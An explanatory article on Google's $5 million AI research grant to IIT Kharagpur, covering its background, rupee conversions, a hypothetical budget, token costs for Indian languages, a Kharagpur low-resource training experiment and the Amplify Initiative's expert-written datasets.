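# Google's $5 million for AI research at IIT Kharagpur

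## What did Google announce, and who are the parties?

On Saturday, 21 November 2026, Google said it would give the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur $5 million for research and training in artificial intelligence. IIT Kharagpur is a publicly funded university in the eastern Indian state of West Bengal and the first of the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of national universities for engineering and science. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, studied there as an undergraduate. Google made the announcement the same day Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the campus for the institute's 75th-anniversary celebrations, which it calls its Platinum Jubilee.

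Part of the money is for what Google calls applied AI research, meaning the use of AI methods on practical problems. Google named four fields for this research: Indic languages (the languages of India, such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil), materials science, agriculture and educational technology. The rest is for AI training and for better AI tools on campus.

Accounts of the announcement often leave out materials science. IANS's *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur* (2026), a news-agency report from the same afternoon, opens with Indic languages, agriculture and education, and mentions materials science only in its sixth paragraph. The reason seems to be that reporters who led with the words of Pichai, Google's chief executive, used the three fields he named when praising the institute's existing work. Google's description of the projects that the new money will support also included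 materials science, the only one of the four fields in which Pichai has a degree.

### The institute and its best-known graduate

IIT Kharagpur was founded in 1951, according to Analytics India Magazine, and marks its foundation day on 18 August. On its Jubilee website, the institute calls itself the first and largest IIT and treats its anniversary as that of the whole IIT system. It also says there that it aims to rank among the world's top ten universities in seven chosen areas, including advanced manufacturing, safety engineering and healthcare. The institute planned a year of celebrations from 18 August 2025, so Modi's visit in November 2026 came about three months after that year ended.

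Pichai's degree is a BTech with honours in metallurgical and materials engineering, according to IIT Kharagpur's account of the honorary doctorate it gave him. President Droupadi Murmu conferred the doctorate at the institute's convocation on 18 December 2023, which Pichai did not attend. V. K. Tewari, the director at the time, later travelled to San Francisco and gave it to him in front of his parents and daughter. Pichai wrote that his parents had always hoped he would get a doctorate and that he thought an honorary one still counted.

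Pichai also met his wife, Anjali, at Kharagpur, where she took a degree in chemical engineering in 1993. She received a distinguished alumnus award at the San Francisco ceremony, where Pichai said that he looked forward to working with the institute on technology "in partnership with Google". Such remarks are common at award ceremonies, and this one isn't evidence of a funding promise. But it shows that both sides were talking about the company, and not only about Pichai, well before any money came up in public.

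Vinod Gupta, a businessman and fellow alumnus, was one of the guests in San Francisco. He has argued for large investments in AI at Kharagpur. In an article about his campaign, Analytics India Magazine suggested that wealthy alumni such as Pichai could provide the money.

### The lead-up

The first recorded step towards the funding was a meeting in December 2025, when Suman Chakraborty, now the institute's director, met Pichai at Google's headquarters during a visit to the United States. Alumni Asoke Deysarkar, Arjun Malhotra, Roy Da Silva and Sailendra Kumar went with him. PTI's *IIT-Kharagpur director meets Google CEO* (2025), a short news-agency item of 19 December, relays a statement that Pichai "expressed strong in-principle support" for a set of educational and research initiatives and agreed in principle to explore a visit to the campus.

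The statement describes the initiatives only in broad terms, as cutting-edge, globally relevant and aimed at local, national and global causes. The PTI item gives no sum or timetable and does not mention AI. Eleven months later, the institute had $5 million for AI. It is reasonable to suppose that the initiatives led to the funding, particularly given what Chakraborty has since said about Pichai's part in it, but nobody has published an account of the intervening months.

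Google and the institute were already working together in at least one of the four research fields, Indic languages, before the announcement. NE Herald's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai at IIT Kharagpur expo stall* describes Pichai stopping at a stall where the institute was showing the Amplify Initiative, a joint project in which local experts write and label data in their own languages to train AI models. Mainack Mondal, a computer scientist at Kharagpur, leads the project. Its co-leader, Partha Pratim Chakrabarti, a former director of the institute (a different person from Chakraborty), received Pichai at the stall.

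In September 2026, Pichai recorded a video message for the anniversary, and the institute shared it on social media. He spends much of it reminiscing. Business Today quotes him on meeting Anjali, learning to program, and carrying floppy disks around campus when computer access was rare. He called his education there "truly a gift".

The rest of Pichai's message is about AI. He said he expected it to spread over the next five years from labs and early adopters to people such as healthcare workers, government officials, farmers, developers and entrepreneurs. He urged the institute to keep applying technology to society's problems. He also gave students much of the credit for progress in AI, and recalled meeting Google's student ambassadors at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi earlier in the year. Google also emphasized use over invention in its announcement two months later, where it described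 the research as "applied" and listed farming among the areas.

### 21 November

Modi was the main event of the day, giving an address and, according to webindia123's *WB* (2026), talking with students. Maiti (2026), in *PM Modi says breaking barriers in thinking has unlocked India's potential*, reports that his main theme was that over the past 12 years India had shown what a country can do once it stops limiting its own thinking. Singha (2026), in *PM Modi Calls For ‘Nation First’ Mindset At IIT Kharagpur’s Platinum Jubilee*, highlights his appeal to put the nation first and his praise for Bengal's part in building the country. Patrika (2026), reporting in Hindi, leads with Modi's recollection that members of parliament had laughed at his promise, made from the Red Fort in Delhi, to build toilets. He then spoke about India's semiconductor programme and the 50 crore people whom, by his count,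 the country has lifted out of poverty. None of these reports' headlines is about Google's money.

Google announced the funding in a blog post. Rediff's *Google's $5 Million Boost For IIT Kharagpur's AI Future* (2026), which carries a PTI report, quotes a company blog post saying that the funding would speed up advanced AI research and help train "India's next generation of scientific and technical talent". Free Press Journal's *'This Will Help Implement PM Modi’s Vision'* says Pichai announced it himself in a blog post. Both accounts could be right if the post was the company's and included a statement from Pichai. The sentence Rediff quotes refers to Google in the third person, which is consistent with this explanation.

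Pichai had agreed to explore a visit to Kharagpur, but none of the coverage places him on campus for the announcement. IANS filed its story from New Delhi and reports that he spoke "on Saturday", without saying where. Free Press Journal says that the announcement came during the anniversary celebrations, while The Pioneer's *Google commits $5 million to IIT Kharagpur for AI research* (2026) says that it coincided with them. The Pioneer's wording is safer for a blog post, because the evidence shows little more than that Google chose the date to match the celebrations.

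His remarks were warm and fairly general. He said that the institute was already doing important work in Indic languages, agriculture and education, and that Google wanted to support that work. According to Free Press Journal, he hoped the partnership would do as much for today's students as the institute had done for him. He also said that the programme would help carry out Prime Minister Modi's vision that the benefits of AI should reach everyone in India.

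That last remark got the most attention, and both IANS and Free Press Journal put Modi's name in their headlines. The prime minister was on campus the same day, so the remark should probably be read as a courtesy to him. It states an aim that Google and the government share, but does not commit Google to any particular way of getting AI tools from a laboratory in Kharagpur to farmers or schoolteachers.

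Google said in a corporate statement with a similar tone that AI which works for everyone "requires deep collaboration and strong academic leadership", and that it expected the research to benefit communities in India and beyond.

Chakraborty mostly talked about Pichai. The director told PTI that Pichai had played a key role in facilitating the funding and that the institute was proud to have an alumnus at the head of Google, according to Free Press Journal. Rediff goes further, reporting that Pichai "envisaged" the support for applied AI research. Chakraborty has good reason to credit Pichai generously after receiving $5 million, but was also in the room in December 2025 and is one of the few people in a position to know.

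Some coverage went further than the director did and attributed the money to Pichai himself. The Free Press Journal headline names him as the one granting it. Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) names Google in its headline but opens the article with the label "Sundar Pichai Gift to IIT Kharagpur". Both articles go on to say that the money comes from Google. A personal donation from a rich graduate would be private money given for private reasons, whereas Google is a company with products to sell in India and an interest in the people the institute trains. Even so, Pichai's influence may well explain why Google chose Kharagpur over another university.

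### Forty-six crore, or forty-two?

Indian newspapers usually give large sums in crores. A crore is ten million, so the 50 crore people in Modi's speech are 500 million, and Rs 46 crore is Rs 460 million. Google's post, as PTI quotes it, gives the sum in dollars. The rupee figures differ and look like conversions by the newsrooms.

Rediff, Free Press Journal and The Pioneer put the $5 million at about Rs 46 crore, which implies an exchange rate of Rs 92 to the dollar. Nath, writing in Malayalam for the news outlet Metro Vaartha, puts it at about Rs 45 crore (Rs 90 to the dollar), and Moneycontrol Hindi puts it at about Rs 42 crore (Rs 84 to the dollar).

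Google announced the funding on a Saturday, so the relevant exchange rate is Friday's close. The New Indian Express' *Rupee breaches 93-per-dollar mark as foreign inflows and equity rally lift sentiment* (2026) provisionally gives it as Rs 92.67 to the dollar, and Rao's *Rupee today, November 22* (2026) gives Rs 92.62. Rao's article is dated Sunday, but the previous close it gives, Rs 93.32, matches Thursday's close in The New Indian Express, so both describe the same Friday session. At either rate, $5 million comes to Rs 46.3 crore, the figure most reports gave.

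No other recent day's exchange rate would make $5 million worth Rs 42 crore. That figure implies a rate of 84 rupees to the dollar, but on Friday the rupee closed stronger than 93 for the first time in more than seven months. Most likely somebody used an old exchange rate. The Rs 42 crore figure is too low by about Rs 4.3 crore (some $470,000), more than nine per cent of the whole sum, but it refers to the same award.

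Even the correct rupee figure applies only to that day's exchange rate. A week earlier, on 13 November, the rupee closed at 94.19 to the dollar, and $5 million would have been worth Rs 47.1 crore. If Google pays in dollar instalments, the institute's budget in rupees will rise and fall with the exchange rate.

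## What will the $5 million pay for?

Google said the money will pay for applied AI research, AI education, and what it calls capacity building, which means better AI tools for the institute. It is not clear how much will go to each.

### Research, teaching and tools

The institute's researchers and students will carry out the projects in Google's four fields, according to IANS. The word "applied" narrows the range of projects a little. Adapting an existing speech model to a language spoken near the campus would clearly qualify, but a mathematical study of why speech models work probably wouldn't. The line is harder to draw in materials science, where a better way of predicting a material's properties can be both a new method and a practical result.

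The education money is for AI training and for writing new courses. IANS says the training is for students, faculty members and "educators", while Free Press Journal lists school teachers instead of educators. If school teachers are included, the institute will have to spend some of the money off campus. It can teach its own students in its lecture halls with existing staff, but to train school teachers it would need trainers, materials in the teachers' languages and probably the cooperation of state education departments.

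Capacity building is the vaguest of the three. Free Press Journal describes it as spending on the university's "AI frameworks and tooling". Neither requires a new building. A framework is a software library that programmers use to build and train AI models, and tooling usually means the programs around it, for jobs such as cleaning data, tracking experiments and running a finished model.

Some newsrooms wrote more broadly of infrastructure, which could include laboratories, networks or a data centre. The Pioneer put "campus infrastructure" in its headline, and an earlier Free Press Journal article, *Google Bets Big On India's AI Future* (2026), mentions "research infrastructure across the campus". The narrower wording, frameworks and tools, is probably closer to Google's, since IANS also uses it and attributes its account of the projects to the company.

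IIT Kharagpur's own fundraising targets are another reason to doubt that Google's money will pay for major infrastructure. For its Platinum Jubilee, the institute asked alumni for Rs 50 crore for digital infrastructure, which covers a data centre and administrative software, Rs 50 crore for a central research laboratory, and Rs 155 crore to upgrade laboratories across its departments. Google's Rs 46 crore is less than the digital infrastructure target alone, and it also has to pay for research and teaching.

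### Six terms missing from the coverage

Reporters quoted Google's post and paraphrased its list of uses, but they left out six terms that largely determine what the money is worth to the institute:

- how the sum divides among the three uses
- how long Google will take to pay it
- whether Google or its philanthropic arm, Google.org, is the payer
- who chooses the projects
- who owns the data and the results
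- whether credits for Google's cloud computing service count towards the $5 million

Google and the institute may well have settled all of these in private.

The split matters because $5 million is a small sum once divided. If research took half and the four fields shared it equally, each would have $625,000, or about Rs 5.8 crore, for the whole life of the programme. That is enough for a few research groups per field. If most of the money went on courses instead, research would be a minor part of the programme.

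The payment schedule matters mainly because doctoral students usually need four or five years to finish. Rs 46 crore paid over two years is Rs 23 crore a year, a large budget that would run out before a new student could write a thesis. Over ten years it is only Rs 4.6 crore a year, but the institute could make long-term plans with it.

The sentence that Rediff quotes from the company's post begins "Google is providing" and doesn't mention Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. This wording suggests that the company itself is paying, though people at Google could easily write "Google" and mean either. By contrast, Google's *Powering India's AI Progress*, which announced $8 million for four government-backed AI centres, named Google.org as the source. The difference matters because a philanthropic arm normally has to justify a grant by its public benefit, whereas a company's research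 or marketing department can also justify one by what the company gets out of it.

Google chose the four fields, but someone still has to choose the projects within them. A committee of Kharagpur professors might be more likely than a joint committee with Google to fund good science that is of no use to the company. A later section covers the evidence on how funders' terms affect research.

Ownership is likely to matter most in the language work, where the main product may be a dataset. Anyone, including Google's competitors, can train a model on the recordings and translations if the institute publishes them freely, but only Google can if it gets exclusive rights. When Google brought the Amplify Initiative to India, it said in *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* that the aim was to give language developers free data. That is a mildly encouraging precedent, but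 nothing in the coverage extends the promise to the $5 million.

Some of the $5 million could also be cloud credits, which are vouchers for computing time on a company's own machines. Technology companies often include credits in university awards and count them at list price, which is more than the computing costs them to supply. The institute could not use credits to pay a student or a translator. The phrase "USD 5 million in funding" in Rediff's quotation sounds like cash, but a company could also use it for a package of cash and credits. Credits would fit most naturally in the money for tools.

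### Gift or contract?

Knowing how the institute will receive the money would answer several of these questions, because Kharagpur has different rules for donations and sponsored research.

A donor can give towards a particular cause or leave the choice to the institute. IIT Kharagpur says on its Jubilee website that it treats donations without a chosen cause as general endowment, which an endowment committee administers. IIT Kharagpur Foundation (USA)'s *2025 Annual Report* lists one donor's "unrestricted donation" of $10,398 and another's gift of $125,000 for a research fund in imaging. In research funding, an unrestricted gift is one that comes without a contract setting the work to be done or the rights to its results.

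The institute invests an endowed gift and spends from the interest, so the money lasts but pays out slowly. KGP Chronicle's *A Kgpian for A Kgpian* reports that four graduating classes gave Rs 3.6 crore this way in 2019, with only part of the interest available to spend each year. If the institute endowed Google's Rs 46 crore and earned an assumed 7 per cent a year, the interest would be about Rs 3.2 crore a year, and the institute would spend less than that.

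A sponsored project involves much more paperwork. The professor in charge, the principal investigator, fills in IIT Kharagpur's *SRIC Project Acceptance form* and attaches the funder's sanction letter, which approves the grant. The professor has to give the project's title, duration and starting date, and divide each year's budget into salaries and fellowships, equipment, consumables, travel, service charges and so on. The form also has spaces for any payment in instalments and for the number of staff and their pay. The head of department then recommends the project, and it goes to the dean.

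After that, a central office takes over much of the administration. According to IIT Kharagpur's *The Sponsored Research & Industrial Consultancy (SRIC) Cell*, this office does the accounts, recruits research staff, deals with the funder and protects intellectual property. It has 1,125 research projects in progress, so the institute already has a system for handling Google's money. There is a separate process for consultancy, in which a client pays for a professor's expertise. The professor submits the client's request with IIT Kharagpur's *Consultancy Project Acceptance Form*. Google describes projects by researchers and students, which doesn't sound like consultancy.

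Under a contract, Google and the institute would have to negotiate who owns the resulting intellectual property. At IIT Kanpur, a sister institute, the institute and the funder agree on this for each project, and the *Detailed Guideline Notes for Sponsored Research Projects* recommends that they share ownership. Kharagpur may do things differently, but a shared patent or dataset would not be surprising there either. Google would have no contractual claim if the money were an unrestricted gift.

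Some of the money may go to overhead, the share of a project's funds that an institute keeps for general costs such as electricity and administration. IIT Kharagpur's *Research Activities* page links to a set of overhead rules. IIT Mandi, a newer institute, expects overhead of 20 per cent on sponsored research and 30 per cent on consultancy. It puts 60 per cent of the research overhead into its own reserves and divides the rest among the investigator, the department and the research office. A 20 per cent charge on Google's money would come to about Rs 9 crore, though a donation may be exempt.

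Google named fields and activities for the money, so it seems unlikely to go into the general endowment. The description so far is too vague to fill in a project form. The money seems most likely to be either a donation with named purposes or several sponsored projects, each with its own investigator and budget.

### An illustrative budget

Neither Google nor the institute has published a budget, so the one below is an illustration. The split, the five-year period and several of the prices are assumptions. Over five years, Rs 46 crore comes to Rs 9.2 crore a year.

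The cost of doctoral students is the easiest to estimate, because Indian institutes pay research fellows on largely the same scale. IIT Kanpur (2026) offers a junior research fellow Rs 37,000 a month for the first two years and Rs 42,000 after that. The job site ServiceSetu (2026) lists the same rates for a post at Kharagpur. Five years at those rates cost Rs 24 lakh (a lakh is 100,000), or an average of Rs 4.8 lakh a year, before any housing allowance.

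More senior researchers cost somewhat more. MySarkariNaukri's *IIT Kharagpur Recruitment 2026* (2026), another job listing, gives pay of up to Rs 67,000 a month (about Rs 8 lakh a year) for a group of posts that includes a project research scientist.

Language annotators, who write, translate or label text and speech for AI models, have no comparable pay scale, so the budget assumes Rs 300 an hour. It prices computing at Rs 65 per GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip for training AI models. The Indian government gave that figure in 2025 for the subsidised chips it offers to universities and start-ups through the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI programme. The budget takes its 20 per cent overhead rate from IIT Mandi.

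| Item | Price used | Cost per year | What it buys each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral fellows | Rs 4.8 lakh a year | Rs 1.92 crore | 40 fellows |
| Research staff | Rs 8.04 lakh a year | Rs 1.61 crore | 20 researchers |
| Language annotators | Rs 300 an hour (assumed) | Rs 1.20 crore | 40,000 hours |
| Computing | Rs 65 per GPU-hour | Rs 1.30 crore | 200,000 GPU-hours |
| Courses, tools, travel and equipment | Remainder | Rs 1.33 crore | Depends on the mix |
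| Overhead | 20 per cent (assumed) | Rs 1.84 crore | General costs of the institute |

Researchers cost little at IIT Kharagpur by the standards of AI research. If the institute spent the whole Rs 9.2 crore on doctoral fellows, it could support about 190 at a time. The 40 in the table would still be a substantial group. In August, IIT Kharagpur (2026) advertised for two junior research fellows for a mathematics project on encryption and, in a companion notice, for one research associate. The table's fellows and researchers could staff twenty projects of that size, or five in each of Google's four fields.

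The annotation money would also pay for a fair amount of data. If an annotator can translate or check twenty sentences an hour, 40,000 hours would yield 800,000 sentences a year, or 80,000 in each of ten languages.

This split favours research, so education gets less. If half of the remainder went on short courses at an assumed Rs 5,000 a head, about 1,300 teachers could attend each year. A reader who thinks Google cares more about teaching than research could shift money from fellowships to courses, which would mean roughly one fewer doctoral fellow for every 96 teachers added.

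The computing line is the most likely to be wrong. The rate of Rs 65 an hour depends on a government subsidy, and the institute would have to get an allocation of chips. At a commercial price of, say, $3 an hour (about Rs 278), the same money buys only 47,000 GPU-hours. Cloud credits counted at a commercial price could likewise buy less than a quarter of the computing that the same sum in cash would buy at the subsidised rate.

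### What kind of AI research does that allow?

Even with the subsidy, 200,000 GPU-hours a year equals about 23 chips running day and night. That is plenty for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, such as Bengali speech or pictures of diseased rice. It would even be enough to train a small model from scratch. In 2023, Meta reported using about 184,000 GPU-hours to train the smallest version of Llama 2, its family of downloadable language models.

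The $5 million would not pay for training a leading model. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing needed to train Gemini Ultra, Google's best model at the end of 2023, cost $191 million, 38 times what Google is giving Kharagpur. Newer models have long since overtaken Gemini Ultra.

The best counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model in 2024 for a reported $5.6 million, close to the size of Google's award. At India's subsidised price, the same 2.8 million GPU-hours would cost only about Rs 18 crore. But DeepSeek itself pointed out that its figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. That run also used about 2,000 chips at once for roughly two months, and it would take fourteen years with the computing in the illustrative budget.

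The $5 million is much better suited to research limited by something other than computing power. A Kharagpur team could pay native speakers to record a language with little digital text, test existing models on questions from Indian farmers, or run laboratory experiments to check a model's predictions about a new alloy.

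## What can the money do for AI in Indian languages?

A few crore rupees would probably achieve more in Indic languages than in any of Google's other three fields. The leading language models are fairly good at Hindi but weaker in most of India's other languages, and some recent improvements have not reached the smallest ones at all.

### Why models do worse in many Indian languages

The main problem for AI in Indian languages is a shortage of text. Language models learn from examples, mostly from the internet, and English makes up over 90 per cent of most large models' training text, according to *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or recorded speech for a model to learn from. India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages, and Indians speak hundreds of other languages and dialects.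 *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026) counts more than 200 datasets for Indian languages, but they cover some languages far better than others.

Santali has about seven million speakers in eastern India, including many in the districts around Kharagpur, but it is still a low-resource language because very little of what they say ends up online.

The number of scripts makes the shortage worse. Indian languages use about a dozen, and some languages use more than one. Kashmiri speakers write in both the Arabic script and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, which splits an already small stock of text in two.

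Many people also type Indian languages in Latin letters and mix in English words. Hindi written this way is called Hinglish. It has no standard spelling, so two people may write the same word differently. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* describes such text as still difficult for the best multilingual models, partly because existing datasets contain too few variations in spelling and pronunciation. A model trained on a great deal of newspaper Hindi may still misinterpret an ordinary text message.

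AI that works with speech also has to handle dialects and accents. Google funds Project Vaani, in which the Indian Institute of Science records people across India. According to Google, the project had released nearly 21,500 hours of audio in 86 languages from more than 112,000 speakers by July 2025. It had transcribed only 835 of those hours, or about 4 per cent. Speech-recognition systems learn best from recordings with matching text, so the main shortage is people who can transcribe these languages.

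### Tokens per word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. To build one, engineers usually start with single bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and repeatedly merge the pairs that occur most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word becomes a single token, while a Santali word stays split into several. A letter in most Indian scripts takes three bytes, so a letter without its own token can take three tokens.

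*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, uses an average of 1.24 tokens per word in English and 16.78 in Odia, the main language of Odisha, which borders West Bengal. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B does better, averaging 6.79 in Odia.

The measure is a little unfair to some languages. A single Tamil word can contain grammar that English spreads over several words, so Tamil would score badly even with a good tokenizer. Comparing the same sentence in different languages avoids this problem.

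Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) made that comparison in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, using 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations. They tested several tokenizers, including the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and also used for GPT-5. The table gives their results for an average sentence on that tokenizer, the number of such sentences that fit into 100,000 tokens, and the monthly cost of an imaginary customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-5 mini. The Santali cost is an extrapolation from their ratio.

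| Language | Tokens for an average sentence | Sentences in 100,000 tokens | Chatbot cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 3,800 | Rs 9,400 |
| Hindi | 41 | 2,400 | Rs 14,900 |
| Odia | 131 | 770 | Rs 47,300 |
| Santali | 358 | 280 | Rs 130,000 |

Companies charge by the token, so the Santali service costs almost 14 times as much as the English one for the same conversations. Santali users also wait longer for each answer. A model can process only a fixed number of tokens at once, so one with room for a 100-page report in English has room for only about seven pages of it in Santali.

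Marathi needs 82 per cent more tokens than English over full sentences. A short sentence such as "I am going to the market today", which takes only six tokens in Marathi, can hide the difference. Script doesn't fully explain the higher counts in Indian languages, since Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs 1.8 times as many tokens as English.

The choice of model can matter more to a buyer than the choice of language. In the same study, the English chatbot costs about 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Sarvam's tokenizer is also much fairer to small languages, needing only 1.8 times as many tokens for Santali as for English. So the extra cost of a small language depends mostly on how engineers build the tokenizer.

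### How far behind are the models?

A model that needs few tokens can still give bad answers, so quality has to be tested separately. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn questions into working database queries, using the same questions in English, five Indian languages and Hinglish. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the drop reached at least 10.9 points.

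Within each model, the languages that needed more tokens also had larger losses. Across all 24 model-language pairs the correlation was a moderate 0.59, and the benchmark paper describes token counts as only one contributing factor. That seems right, because a shortage of training text would cause both the bad tokenization and the bad answers, and a new tokenizer would fix only the tokenization.

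DeepSeek's results are good news for the larger languages, and models newer than these two have probably narrowed the gap further. But models answer this test in computer code, so a correct answer shows that a model understood the question, not that it could have replied in decent Odia. *Structural Silence* (2026) reviews evaluations of Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers worldwide. It concludes that general-purpose models do substantially worse on Bengali tasks than on equivalent English ones, by amounts that vary with the model and the task.

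The smallest languages have been much further behind. Some of the clearest figures come from Kharagpur.

### A cheap experiment at Kharagpur

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages*, Nag, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) looked for an inexpensive way to improve an existing model. Three of the four authors were at IIT Kharagpur and the fourth was at IIT Bombay. They trained Llama-3-8B, which is small enough for a university to retrain, on at most 30,000 additional sentences in each of nine Indian languages.

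They picked the sentences by score. A sentence scored well if its words often appeared near other well-connected words, as measured by PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. It also scored well if its words contained tokens found in many other words. They hoped these sentences would teach the model more than the same number of other sentences.

The table shows how well the model translated from English into six of the languages. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

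| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| Bengali | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| Telugu | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Bodo | 0.9 | 20.3 |
| Konkani | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| Santali | 0.6 | 12.2 |

Before the extra training, Llama could hardly produce Bodo, Konkani or Santali. Afterwards it produced poor translations, which is a real improvement. Translation quality barely changed for the three larger languages, presumably because the model had already been trained on plenty of text in them.

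These results are somewhat inflated because the team tried 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 sentences and reported the best score for each task. Its way of choosing sentences was also unreliable. In Konkani, the model did as poorly as before when given the lowest-ranked sentences, but in Santali those sentences produced a score of 16.5, better than the highest-ranked ones.

For six of the nine languages, training also lowered the model's score on a test of questions with English answers, apparently because the model lost some of its English. When the team later added 20,000 English sentences to the training data, the English scores held steady or improved in most cases.

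The researchers also tried adding up to 300 new tokens to the model's vocabulary. This cut the average Santali translation from 344 tokens to 139 and improved the model's Santali summaries, but its score for answering questions in Santali fell from 0.67 to 0.26. Increasing the amounts to 100,000 sentences and 2,000 new tokens lowered the Santali translation score to 4.5. The team suggests that its low-cost training was too short for the model to absorb that much.

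Llama-3-8B is an old, small model, and a newer one would be a better starting point, but the experiment is still a useful guide to cost. At the illustrative budget's rates for annotators, 30,000 new sentences would cost Rs 4.5 lakh, or just under $5,000. A Kharagpur team could produce that much text in each of ten small languages for Rs 45 lakh, about 1 per cent of Google's money.

### How the Amplify Initiative works

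More Santali sentences will help a model write the language, but they won't necessarily cover what a nurse or a schoolteacher in a Santali village needs to know. The Amplify Initiative is an attempt to collect that kind of knowledge. Google Research first ran it with Uganda's Makerere University in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda.

According to Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, the local researchers and Google first choose subjects that matter in the region, such as health, education or access to banking. They break these down into topics and recruit people who know them, such as nurses, midwives and doctors for health. These experts then take a course, in workshops and on an Android app, about how language models work and how they can do harm. The app lets them start writing only after they finish the training.

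Each expert writes queries likely to draw a harmful or false answer from a model. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, 2025), a shorter account on Google's research site, gives the example of a query about a type of clay that some Ugandan women eat during pregnancy. The practice is common there and may be risky, and a model whose training data doesn't mention it could easily give bad advice.

The expert labels the query with its topic, the kind of problem it raises (such as misinformation or a stereotype) and any social group it concerns. Meanwhile the app checks that the query is relevant and not too similar to an earlier one. After the experts have written queries for a few weeks, team members who know the language and region translate the queries and check that they make sense and fit local conditions. They use AI tools for part of this work. The experts receive money, certificates or credit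 as authors, depending on the country.

The pilot produced 8,091 queries by 155 experts in English and six African languages, though Google has described all seven languages as African. English accounts for over 60 per cent of the queries, which leaves about 3,200 for the other six languages, or some 530 each on average. That is enough to test a model in Luganda or Igbo, but far too few to train one in either language.

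The team had several problems that a project in India could also expect. Experienced professionals were too busy, so the team recruited younger ones, and the quality of the queries dipped slightly. Checking Luganda and Igbo was hard because those languages have few digital dictionaries. Some participants in Uganda were afraid to write about sexual orientation. Many people would have been more comfortable speaking than typing, and the same is probably true of many Santali speakers.

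Google has open-sourced the data, so anyone can use it to test or train a model. In *Amplifying Global Voices*, Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (2026) used an enlarged set of 10,044 queries from 213 experts to train a safety filter built from Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. The filter's accuracy at spotting culturally unsafe queries about sub-Saharan Africa rose from 32 to 75 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that a small expert dataset can change what a model does, though it concerns a filter for dangerous questions and not the quality of the answers.

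### The Indian project

When Google brought Amplify to India in July 2025, it said that IIT Kharagpur would start with datasets on issues such as healthcare and safety in several Indic languages. NE Herald later described two kinds of data. One is teaching advice that takes account of the local language, culture and examination format. The other is information about how safe particular places are and how that changes over time. Both involve local knowledge that is often missing from websites.

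Gunjan Balde, a doctoral student, is a main contributor to the research project, which Mondal and Chakrabarti lead. The method may differ from the African one. Rashid wrote in 2025 that experts might ask Gemini questions in their own languages and correct its answers. Corrected answers would be more useful than hostile questions for training a model, because they give it examples of good replies.

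The Indian project does not appear to have published a dataset or a paper after about sixteen months. That is a little slow but not alarming, because the project has to recruit and train experts before it can collect any data.

Balde and Mondal have since published related work. In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) replaced little-used tokens in two downloadable models with new ones for medical and legal terms. The models wrote better summaries, and the training took 35 to 55 per cent less time than ordinary further training. Neither this paper nor their 2025 study of medical summaries is about Indian languages, but a model that splits a rare medical word into pieces has much the same trouble with an Odia word. Niloy Ganguly, also of Kharagpur, is an author of both papers and of the experiment with Santali and Bodo, so the institute has people who could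 apply the method to Indian languages.

None of the coverage of the $5 million says that any of it will go to Amplify. If some did, it could easily pay for a dataset larger than the African pilot. Suppose writing, labelling and checking a query takes an hour in all and experts earn Rs 1,000 an hour. Ten thousand queries would then cost Rs 1 crore, about a sixth of the Rs 5.8 crore that each field would get if research took half of Google's money.

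### Will the big companies close the gap anyway?

The leading companies will probably fix the problem for Hindi themselves. When OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the number of tokens for a Hindi sentence fell from 4.8 times the English number to 1.6 times. Google reported a marked drop in token counts for Indic languages between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5. Das (2025), in *Google brings Indic language AI to agriculture and healthcare*, reports that the company has built 29 Indic languages and dialects into Gemini. A university team that spent its share of the money on collecting more ordinary Hindi text would be doing work that companies already have good reason to do.

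The argument is weaker for small languages. The tokenizer change that helped Hindi so much made Santali slightly worse, raising its token count from 12.8 to 13.7 times that of English. Arimbur and colleagues report in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) that one version of their own tokenizer needs only 14 per cent of GPT-4o's tokens for Santali, so the language is not especially hard to tokenize. A large company could have done the same but most likely had little commercial reason to.

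BharatGen, a government-backed consortium that includes IIT Bombay, has also made progress here by designing its own tokenizer for its model Param-1. According to *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), the tokenizer needs 1.43 tokens per Hindi word, compared with 2.65 for the Llama tokenizer.

A company that wants to cover a small language still needs a source of data. Google gets Indian speech data from the Indian Institute of Science and is getting local knowledge from IIT Kharagpur. It also supports a language-technology hub at IIT Bombay. Companies are therefore closing the gap partly through university work that they have paid for.

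Some of the knowledge isn't online in any language, so no amount of computing power can extract it from the web. *AI for India* (2026), in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, gives an example from Manu Chopra, a co-founder of the data company Karya. Chopra grew up in Delhi among amaltas trees and remembered how their yellow flowers looked and smelled, but learned how they taste only last year, from Bimala Bari, a member of the Ho tribe in the state of Jharkhand.

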